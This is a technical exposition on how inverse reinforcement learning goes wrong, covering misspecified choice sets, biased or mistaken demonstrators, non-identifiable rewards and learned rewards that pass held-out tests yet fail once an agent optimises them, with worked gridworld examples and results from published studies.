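A learner can be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Freedman and colleagues call this choice set misspecification, and their shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts is an example. Let $C_D$ be the set of trajectories the demonstrator chose among and $C_L$ the set the learner assumes. If the demonstrator does something outside $C_L$, the learner can detect the error and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues study the errors that stay hidden because the demonstrator's choice lies in both sets. They sort these into five classes by how the sets overlap and whether $C_D$, $C_L$ or both contain the best trajectory in their union, as judged by the true reward.

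| Class | Who has the best trajectory | Learner's set compared with the demonstrator's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Each contains something the other lacks | About 0 |
| B2 | Only the learner's set | Larger | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only the learner's set | Each contains something the other lacks | 2.06 |

The regrets come from four simulated 20-by-20 grids whose squares contained varying amounts of lava. Reaching the goal in one corner earned a reward of 2, and each time step subtracted a fixed amount. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew 24 random pairs of choice sets. A simulated person took the best trajectory in $C_D$, and the researchers inferred the reward from it twice, once with $C_D$ and once with $C_L$. They then planned a route under each inferred reward. Regret is how much less true reward the route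 based on $C_L$ earned than the route based on $C_D$. It can be negative, because a wrong choice set sometimes happens to produce a better route.

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set usually made no difference to the robot's route. The averages reflect a minority of trials. In class B3, the average regret is about equal to the value of reaching the goal, and half of it comes from a single trial with a regret of 24.7. Twenty-four trials are enough to show that regret in class B3 can be large, but too few to estimate its typical size.

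Class B3 is so harmful because it can reverse the inference. In one example, the person has only two trajectories available, both poor, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set contains this trajectory and several others, all shorter and with less lava, so the learner infers that the person likes both long walks and lava, which is the opposite of the truth. Including the person's other trajectory in the set would have shown that the person passed up a route with even more lava. In the corresponding example of class B2, the learner correctly infers a dislike of lava, though it still infers a liking for long walks.

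Freedman and colleagues added a grid that models a plausible human habit, because real errors do not arise from random choice sets. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a trip ends, and so consider only trajectories that finish there. The learner also considered a trajectory that avoided the lava altogether and ended elsewhere. Including that one extra trajectory led to a regret of 0.67, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

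In classes A1 and A2 the results mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Write $G(C, c)$ for the true reward a robot earns after it interprets the choice $c$ as a selection from the set $C$. If the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set, swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret:

$$\text{regret}(C_D, C_L) = G(C_D, c) - G(C_L, c) = -\,\text{regret}(C_L, C_D)$$

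If every pair of sets is also as likely as its mirror image, the gains and losses cancel and the average regret is zero. Extra options can even help in class A2. The demonstrator would have rejected them if it had known about them, so the learner's comparisons are correct even though the demonstrator never made them. The theorem doesn't cover class B, where the demonstrator would have made a different choice if it had chosen from the larger set. It also assumes that errors in both directions are equally common, which is unlikely if learners tend to work from complete maps and demonstrators do not.

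### The detour the robot did not know about

Suppose the robot has a mud cost of 10 and doesn't know about the detour in yard B, so it drives through the mud to the door at a total cost of 14. The learner's map shows the detour, which has a cost of 8. If the learner assumes that the robot is optimal and knew both paths, it concludes that a mud patch costs at most 4 steps.

With $\beta = 1$, the strength of the evidence from this one crossing depends heavily on what the learner assumes about the detour.

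| Learner's assumption | Probability of the direct path, mud cost 3 | Probability of the direct path, mud cost 10 | Odds in favour of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knew both paths | 0.731 | 0.0025 | 296 to 1 |
| The robot knew only the direct path | 1 | 1 | Even |
| A 90% chance that it knew both | 0.758 | 0.102 | 7.4 to 1 |

When a robot has only one option, taking it gives no evidence about the robot's goal. But when the learner assumes the robot had two options and combines this crossing with the detour in yard A, it calculates odds of 216 to 1 for a mud cost of 3. It got the same odds earlier from the two crossings, when 3 was the true cost.

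Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of a large choice set, which makes class A2 more likely and class B3 less likely. This advice fails in Yard B. The learner's set contains every path the robot knew about plus one more, so the error is in class B2. Class B2 normally offers protection because the demonstrator passed up something worse, but this robot knew of no alternative to the path it took. A smaller set containing only the direct path would have been correct.

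More generally, enlarging the set helps when it adds trajectories worse than the demonstrated one, and hurts when it adds better ones that the demonstrator lacked. The learner can't tell beforehand which trajectories are better, because that depends on the reward it is trying to infer. A more cautious approach is to give each trajectory a probability of having been available, as in the last row of the table. A 10% chance that the robot didn't know about the detour weakens the evidence by a factor of 40. The learner still needs a basis for that 10%, such as a record of where the robot has been.

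### Similar options that count more than once

A large choice set has a further drawback under the Boltzmann model, which counts every trajectory separately even if several are nearly the same. Suppose the robot's mud cost is 3 and it takes the detour on 73% of its crossings of yard A. If the learner's map contains one direct path, it infers the right cost. If the map contains three almost identical versions of the direct path, the learner needs a larger penalty to explain why the robot avoids all three:

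$$\frac{e^{c-2}}{e^{c-2} + 3} = 0.731 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 3 + \ln 3 \approx 4.1$$

That is enough to change the prediction for yard B, where a robot with a mud cost above 4 prefers the detour.

*LESS is More* reports a test of whether people choose this way. One group chose between two equally long routes round an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, much like the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left falls to 23%, but 41% of the 37 people in this group still went left. The paper's alternative divides the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

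$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau' \in C} s(\tau, \tau')}$$

where $s$ measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. This model predicts 47.5%, and the difference from 41% is well within chance for so few people. The result is strong enough to count against the Boltzmann prediction, but less informative about whether the correction has the right form.

The Boltzmann model also makes a learner infer too little from a demonstration surrounded by many similar trajectories, because it gives that demonstration a low probability under every reward that favours it. The learner infers too much from a demonstration with few neighbours. The researchers checked this on a robot arm that 12 people guided by hand as it carried a coffee mug. They inferred each person's reward repeatedly, with different random samples of alternatives. On the task of keeping the mug away from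 a laptop, the Boltzmann results varied more between samples than the corrected model's when the samples contained 100 trajectories or fewer, but not when they contained 300.

The correction also has drawbacks. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent results, although consistency doesn't show that they were right. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better when the simulated people followed that model, so the choice between them depends on which one better describes the demonstrator.

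### False beliefs about what actions do

A demonstrator may know every path and still be wrong about where its actions lead. The earlier robot tried only to minimize steps, but it lost three whenever its wheels sank in mud, so it behaved as though mud carried a penalty of 3. A robot that wrongly believes it will sink makes the same choices, so the learner will again infer a penalty of 3. The learner's prediction will fail as soon as the robot finds out that it doesn't sink.

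Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs from behaviour. Their model is a Boltzmann-like choice of actions in which the demonstrator plans with its own idea of the dynamics, $\tilde T$, instead of the true $T$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tilde T}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

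Here $Q$ is the value of an action and $V$ the value of a state, as the demonstrator sees them. A learner usually sets $\tilde T$ equal to $T$ and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues first solve for $\tilde T$ in tasks whose reward they know, then hold it fixed and infer the reward in new tasks.

One experiment used a 7-by-7 grid and a simulated user who had the controls mixed up and might, for example, think the "left" button moved down. A standard method that assumed the user understood the controls failed to learn the user's reward. The same method learned accurate rewards once it used an estimate of the user's beliefs about the controls. A variant that estimated the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance, but much worse than estimating the beliefs first and then the reward.

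Even when the rewards are known, one task is too few to infer what the user believes each action does. Whatever the user really thinks, their actions in that task fit the belief that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues' estimates improved as they added tasks with different targets, because the same beliefs had to explain the user's behaviour in all of them.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft with three thrusters. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. According to the method, a slower version of the game best explained their play. A program then replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect in the real game. Players landed successfully much more often, and their agreement with the statement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25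 on a 7-point scale. This is indirect evidence about their beliefs, since the assistance also slowed the spacecraft by 30%, which might help any player.

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that the demonstrator knows an ordinary fact. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. Untaken actions can be evidence about beliefs as well. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of how well AI models work out what people think and want, includes scenes in which a person searches a home, passes a container and never goes back to check it. If the person wants a small object that could be inside, they probably believe it isn't there. If the learner knows that they believe the container holds a certain object, they probably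 want something else. The learner therefore needs to know something about the person's beliefs before it can use the untaken action to infer their goal.

### Bias and noise

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but only random ones. A robot with a mud cost of 3 and $\beta = 1$ takes the worse path on 27% of its crossings in each yard. As the learner observes more crossings, its estimate still converges to 3, because the model correctly describes how often mistakes of each size occur.

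More data doesn't correct a systematic error. Suppose the robot's mud cost is 3 but a bug in its planner counts every patch twice. In yard B it takes the detour on 88% of crossings, just as a robot with a mud cost of 6 would. The learner's estimate settles on 6, and further crossings make the learner more certain of it. Human errors are often systematic too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that human behaviour differs observably from the data that the standard models generate.

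Steinhardt and Evans show how this can hide a goal that someone cares about deeply. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working on it lowers her utility by 1, finishing it brings an unknown reward, and each day of delay reduces that reward slightly. If she were rational, she would write the paper on the first day or never. Instead, she puts it off for eight days and writes it on the ninth.

They compared two learners. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise, and after six days it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the work. The other also considered hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate burdens much more weight than later ones, and it never became confident that she didn't care about the paper. When Alice finally finished, the noise-only learner could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour, so after nine days of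 observations its estimate of the reward was almost back where it started.

A more accurate model of the demonstrator does not by itself separate its goals from its mistakes. Christiano (2015) illustrates this with the "easy goal inference problem", in which a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, and must find a reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open. The table already predicts the person perfectly, so improving predictive accuracy cannot help. The learner can imitate the person, mistakes included, but to do better than the person it needs to know which behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair".

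He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Why behaviour cannot separate the goal from the competence

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a formal version of this worry. The paper describes a demonstrator by its reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule that converts a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

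Every reward belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. That case sounds contrived, but another one needs only two minus signs. Define the negated planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $p$ maximises the reward, $-p$ minimises it. A robot that dislikes mud and tries to get the highest total takes the detour in yard A. So does a robot that likes mud and extra steps and tries to get the lowest total. The two make the same choice in every yard, so the learner can't use the trajectories they pass up to tell them apart. The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry, since $\beta R$ doesn't change when $\beta$ and $R$ both change sign. Any set of demonstrations is therefore equally likely under both robots, whatever alternatives the learner generates.

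Watching the demonstrator in more environments does not reduce this ambiguity, whereas it can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the learner knows the demonstrator is perfect. The stakes are also higher, because a robot that cannot rule out any reward has no safe policy to fall back on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever policy a robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the worst regret possible.

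Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

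- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else
- the same planner and reward, both negated

The pair we would consider true is probably longer, because it must also specify the demonstrator's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, supported by the observation that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. The argument about negation depends less on this conjecture. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so a preference for simplicity cannot favour the true reward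 over its opposite by any useful amount.

They also assume a reasonable programming language. One could design a language that gives the true pair the shortest name, but only by already knowing the true pair. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

### Where the missing assumption can come from

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough.

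The learner can rule out the negated robot, which has a reward for mud but minimises its reward, with the single assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance by its own standards. This makes $\beta$ positive. Most methods make this assumption implicitly. It is sensible for a delivery robot, but it does not rule out the planner that counts mud twice, because that planner also does better than chance.

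Another reply is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such method as a promising first try. It starts with a flexible planner close to noisy rationality, then adapts it to fit a systematically irrational demonstrator. This starting point serves as a normative assumption, because the method looks first for explanations in which the demonstrator is nearly rational. The method would probably go wrong with the faulty planner, because a correct planner with a mud cost of 6 already fits the data perfectly, so nothing in the data would cause it to adapt.

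The learner can identify such mistakes more reliably in tasks where the reward is known. If the designers set the mud penalty to 3 in a training yard and the robot acts as though it were 6, the learner can discover the double counting there and correct for it elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues also use tasks with known rewards. They note that their algorithm could in principle work without them, but that learning the right beliefs is then usually too difficult. This approach assumes that the demonstrator has the same biases and beliefs in the new task as in the old one, which is plausible for a fault in a robot's software but much less certain for a person who is careful at work and impulsive at home.

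The learner may also be able to look at how the demonstrator decides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a program, the learner could check her code to see whether she calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the learner would need to know what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody can yet identify such variables in a human brain.

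### How much error the choice models tolerate

If some error in the choice model is unavoidable, we need to know how much harm it does. Skalse and Abate give this question an exact form. Let $f$ be the learner's model, which converts a reward into a policy, and let $g$ be the way the demonstrator really behaves. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

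where $R^*$ is the true reward. The model $f$ tolerates the error if every such $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

They prove that $f$ tolerates exactly those demonstrators that behave as $f$ predicts for some harmlessly altered version of their reward. For example, suppose the robot has $\beta = 5$ and the learner assumes $\beta = 1$. The learner infers a step cost of 5 and a mud cost of 15, when the true costs are 1 and 3. The ratio is right, so the ranking of policies is right. This tolerance disappears if the learner fixes the step cost at 1. The learner then infers a mud cost of 7 from yard A and −1 from yard B, so no single cost fits both.

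*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises which errors the three standard models of a demonstrator tolerate. The model of an optimal demonstrator tolerates none. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models tolerate several, and which ones depends on how one measures the error in the reward. None of the three tolerates even a slight mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor, or arbitrary small changes to the observed policy.

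The result about the discount factor concerns the reward terms that cancel over a whole trajectory, which have the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi$ any function of the state. A learner that assumes the wrong factor $\hat\gamma$ considers $\hat\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ harmless. Under the true factor, this term leaves an error of

$$(\hat\gamma - \gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

and $\Phi$ can be as large as one likes. If the factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and $\Phi$ reaches 1,000, the error reaches 10 per step, more than three times the cost of a mud patch.

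A small change in the demonstrator's policy can greatly change the inferred cost, because the Boltzmann model uses logarithms of probabilities, which change a lot when a rare action becomes slightly less rare. Suppose a loose wheel makes a robot with a mud cost of 10 drive through the mud on 1% of its crossings of yard A, instead of almost never. The policy has changed by less than one percentage point, but the learner infers a mud cost of about 6.6.

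These results describe what can go wrong when the learner may choose any reward. A learner that weighs only a short list of features, such as steps and mud, can't express most choices of $\Phi$, so a slightly wrong discount factor would do much less damage in the yards. However, this protection depends on how good the feature list is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error, so it is crucial to know whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the reward. When rewards are unrestricted, small errors in the dynamics, the discount factor or the observed policy can lead to disproportionately large errors in the reward.

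Steinhardt and Evans describe the same concern less formally. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small errors in its account of how the task leads to the goal may bring it below 99%. A learner that picks the more accurate model will then infer the wrong goal.

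### Telling these faults from a wrong reward

A wrong weight causes mismatches wherever the feature occurs, whereas an option that the demonstrator didn't know about or couldn't use causes them in one place. Suppose a nearly optimal robot drives through the mud in yard B, but in a third yard takes twelve extra steps to avoid a similar patch. No single penalty for mud explains both choices. Either the robot didn't know about the detour in yard B or couldn't use it, or the feature list omits something on that path that matters to the robot. If the robot has taken that detour before, it is much less likely that it didn't know about it.

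False beliefs tend to show up when the demonstrator learns the truth. The robot that expects to sink will drive through the mud in yard B, discover that it loses no time, and then take the direct path in yard A too. A fixed reward with fixed beliefs does not predict that switch. The person at the closed café may try the door and then walk to another café, which someone who only wanted a walk would have no reason to do. These signs depend on the demonstrator getting feedback, so a robot that always avoids the mud will not show them, because it never learns that its belief is false.

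Mistakes that are too regular to be noise are a sign of bias. If Alice finishes five papers in a row on the last of nine days, random delay is a poor explanation, because if every day were equally likely, this would happen about once in 59,000 times. When a learner fits $\beta$ along with the reward, a low $\beta$ should therefore be treated as suspect if the behaviour hardly varies.

The learner can check for errors caused by its own choice model without observing new behaviour. It can draw a fresh sample of alternatives, merge near-duplicates, or change the discount factor slightly, then infer the reward again from the same demonstrations. If the mud cost moves from 3 to 4.1 because the map now contains three versions of one path, the change is not evidence about the robot.

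None of these checks detects the planner that counts mud twice. It makes no mistakes that look irregular, it has no false belief that experience could correct, and its behaviour in every yard fits a mud penalty of 6. To find the fault, someone would have to read the planner's code or know the robot's reward in at least one task.

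## How a wrong goal passes the test

Suppose from here on that the demonstrator is competent, and that the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses and knows every option it had. A wrong goal can still pass, because it may match the right one on every trajectory the learner compares and differ on one the learner leaves out.

### Rewards that rank every policy the same way

Some rewards look different but agree about every policy. This happens when they differ only by the terms $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi$ any function of the state, which cancel over a whole trajectory. Over $k$ steps the terms come to

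$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^k\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. If $\Phi$ is zero where the task ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which no policy can affect, so the ranking stays as it was. This change to the reward is called potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it preserves the best policies in any environment.

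In the yards, let each move have a reward of −1, with a further −3 if it begins in mud. With no discounting, let $\Phi = -6$ in mud and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move between dry squares | −1 | −1 |
| Move into mud | −1 | −7 |
| Move out of mud | −4 | +2 |
| Wait in mud | −3 | −3 |

The direct path in yard A earns −7 under both rewards, and the detour earns −6 under both. Comparing paths in either yard cannot distinguish the two rewards, even though the shaped reward seems to describe a robot that aims to get out of mud.

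This does no harm while the robot's actions keep their effects. But suppose the mud dries by itself after one step, and a robot standing in it can either wait or move sideways to an equally good dry square. Under its true goal, waiting is better, with a reward of −3 compared with −4 for moving. If the learner stored the shaped reward by state and action, as in the table, it gives moving +2 and waiting −3, so it wrongly predicts that the robot will move. If it instead attached the extra 6 to the change from mud to dry ground, waiting also receives the 6. Waiting then scores +3 and moving +2, so the learner correctly predicts that the robot will wait. Shaping therefore misleads a learner that has tied the extra term to the action that used to cause the change. The learner can discover the error only by watching the demonstrator in a situation where a familiar action has a new effect.

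Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe another change to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal. When an action has several possible outcomes, one can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a move lands the robot in a puddle half the time. A reward of −4 for the puddle and 0 for dry ground has the same average as −2 for either. If new wheels reduce the chance of the puddle to one in ten, the averages become −0.4 and −2. Whether the robot is willing to make the move with the new wheels would show which reward is wrong. Impossible steps, such as driving through a wall, can have any reward while the wall is there.

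### What one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out how much freedom remains when the learner knows a demonstrator's policy exactly. Their demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational in its choice of actions, and takes each action with some probability. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards that produce its policy $\pi$ are those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

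where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward, and $v(s)$ is then the long-run value of state $s$ to a demonstrator with that reward. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the reward that reproduced the robot's behaviour in yard A and failed in yard B.

Specifying a reward for each of four moves in each of a yard's 100 squares takes 400 numbers. The four move probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy supplies only three independent numbers per square, or 300 in all. One number per square remains undetermined because a choice depends on the immediate reward of an action plus the value of wherever it leads, and watching the choice does not show how much comes from each.

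Whether this freedom matters depends on what the learner wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues give a criterion. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a demonstrator with reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for the answer the learner wants. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

If the data consist of the best path across yard A, the ambiguity between $R_3$ and $R_{10}$ is harmless there but not in yard B.

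Skalse and colleagues also show that an ambiguity in the data carries over to everything the learner calculates from the data, which limits what counterfactual trajectories can do. In a yard the learner has mapped, the map and the demonstrator's policy already determine which trajectories the demonstrator passed up and how often. Scoring more of these trajectories can help the learner use the evidence in the policy, but cannot add to that evidence. New evidence has to come from another environment. Even then, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward remains ambiguous if some shaping of it in one environment matches some shaping of it in the other.

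### Picking one reward from the feasible set

Most learners output a single reward, so they must pick one from the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli note that many methods return an arbitrary member, which generalises well only if it happens to be close to the true reward.

Economists often use a convention instead, such as setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by fixing the average reward under a reference policy at each state, and show that the behaviour then determines a unique reward. The convention is reasonable if the reference action has zero reward, like a shopper's option to leave without buying. It would be wrong for the robot if the reference action were waiting, because waiting in mud has a reward of −3. The method would shift that penalty onto other steps and still report a unique reward, possibly with narrow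 confidence intervals. Those intervals measure only the uncertainty from limited data, not whether the convention is true.

Another approach is to average over the feasible set, which requires a prior. A common choice is to draw the reward for each state and action uniformly between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior, which looks neutral, can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any behaviour. For example, a robot at a junction can either stop or go on to a second junction, where it chooses between two final moves. Each of these four actions gets a random reward from the prior, with no discounting. Going on is then the better choice for about 64% of rewards, because the robot can take the better of the two final moves, whose reward averages 1/3. The prior therefore favours policies that keep the robot's options open.

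Lazzati and Metelli propose a different prior. It places the limits on how much each state is worth in the long run and on how much better or worse each action is than the best one, instead of on the rewards themselves. For an optimal demonstrator, this makes every deterministic policy equally likely beforehand. They then derive a formula for the centroid, the average of all the feasible rewards within these limits. For an optimal demonstrator it is, after rescaling,

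$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the demonstrator takes } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{if it takes another action in } s \end{cases}$$

for every state the demonstrator visits. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator of the kind Cao and colleagues study, the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ again.

The centroid therefore rewards doing what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policy under it is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment, so comparing policies by their regret there would never reveal that the centroid is the wrong goal. They tried it in simulated 10-by-10 grids, where a demonstrator moved right for a few squares and stopped. In the new environment, each arrow command moved the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that planned with the centroid replayed the demonstrator's actions as far as it could. Replaying actions is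 a poor account of the demonstrator's purpose, though it may be a sensible way to act when nothing else is known. A demonstrator heading for a particular place would have changed its commands to get there, and seeing it do so would expose the error. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the even treatment of policies may also disappear in the new environment.

### Features that the comparisons do not vary

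A short list of features removes much of this freedom but leaves gaps of its own. Regret and likelihood depend on the weights only through differences in feature counts between the available paths. Suppose the learner's list consists of steps, mud and flower beds. The detour minus the direct path gives

$$\text{Yard A: } (2, -1, 0), \qquad \text{Yard B: } (4, -1, 0)$$

Neither yard contains a flower bed, so the last number is always zero and the weight of flower beds never affects a score, whether it is −1,000 or +1,000. If the learner's prior treats the weights as independent, its belief about flower beds will not change even after a million crossings, so an inferred weight close to zero would not be evidence about the robot.

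A feature can also be present and still go untested. If every path to the door crosses the same strip of gravel, the gravel adds the same amount to every path's total, so the test can't constrain its weight either. The learner can find untested features before it runs any test by listing how the demonstrated path differs from each alternative on each feature, then looking for features where every difference is zero. To test those features, it needs to see the robot choose between a path across a flower bed and a path around it, or between a gravel path and a smooth one.

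Features that always occur together are harder to notice because none of the columns is zero. Suppose every patch of mud in both yards lies in the shade. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the scores:

$$w_{\text{mud}} + w_{\text{shade}} = -3$$

The robot may dislike mud, or it may run on solar power and not care about mud. A weight of −10 for mud and +7 for shade would fit equally well. More crossings make the learner surer of the sum of the two weights but give it no information about how that sum is divided between mud and shade. One patch of sunny mud or shady dry ground, with a detour of suitable length, would distinguish these goals.

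The same thing happens in video games. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions that trained agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. Moving the coin would show which of the two an agent had learned.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in three simulated robot tasks. Their learner received pairs of trajectories, each with a label for the better one. Each label is a Boltzmann choice from a set of two. They generated the trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to an expert, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs. They tested each learned reward on held-out pairs, then trained a new agent to maximise it and compared that agent with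 one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned reward earned by the agent trained on it | Learned reward earned by the agent trained on the true reward | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

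All three rewards would pass a test on held-out comparisons. The columns of learned reward show that the worse agent got the higher score in every task, so poor training did not cause the failures.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The distance to the mouth therefore rose and fell together with the signed difference in position, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward used the signed difference, so it gave a higher score to moving the spoon behind the patient's head than to feeding the patient. A single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would have exposed this error.

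Removing irrelevant features greatly improved performance on the reaching task but did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the learned reward used it in the wrong form. A missing feature did even more damage. When the learner could not observe the food on the spoon, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%, although an agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. Accuracy on unseen pairs predicted behaviour poorly throughout. Tien and colleagues found that one reward with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

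### When a planner searches further than the test

Those agents failed because training took them to places that the comparisons had not covered. A reward can be accurate near the demonstrations and wrong elsewhere, and a test will not detect the error if its alternatives come from the same region as the training data.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), researchers trained a model directly on the true reward values along an expert's trajectories, so it did not have to infer anything from choices. Its outputs closely matched the true reward in the original gridworld. Even with this advantage, they differed sharply from it in a changed gridworld, where they would have encouraged an agent to head for an object that destroyed the goal.

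Planning makes the problem worse, because a planner exploits overestimates in the reward just as it does in the world model. Suppose the learner correctly scores the demonstrated path at −6. Another 1,000 unfamiliar paths are each worth −10, but the learner's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each of these paths has a 2.3% chance of outscoring the demonstration, so the learned reward will pass a test on 20 of them 63% of the time. A planner that searches all 1,000 will find about 23 that outscore the demonstration, and the best will typically score about −3.5.

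*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) tests for such errors with policies known to be poor. Its method, Bayesian REX, uses 12 ranked demonstrations of an Atari game, without the game's score, to infer a probability distribution over possible rewards. It then draws 200,000 rewards from that distribution. The researchers scored several policies under all of these rewards and recorded each policy's mean score and 5th percentile, the score it falls below under only 5% of the sampled rewards. The policies included A and D, taken from early and late in an agent's training on the real score, and an idle policy that never does anything.

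| Game | Policy | Mean under the belief | 5th percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

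The mean ranks the idle policy above D in both games. Better policies in Beam Rider also last longer, so the learner could easily have learned to reward survival instead of success. The idle agent survives until the emulator stops the game after nearly 100,000 steps, so even a tiny reward per step adds up to a large total. Survival and success are another pair of confounded features, and the idle policy separates them because it survives without succeeding.

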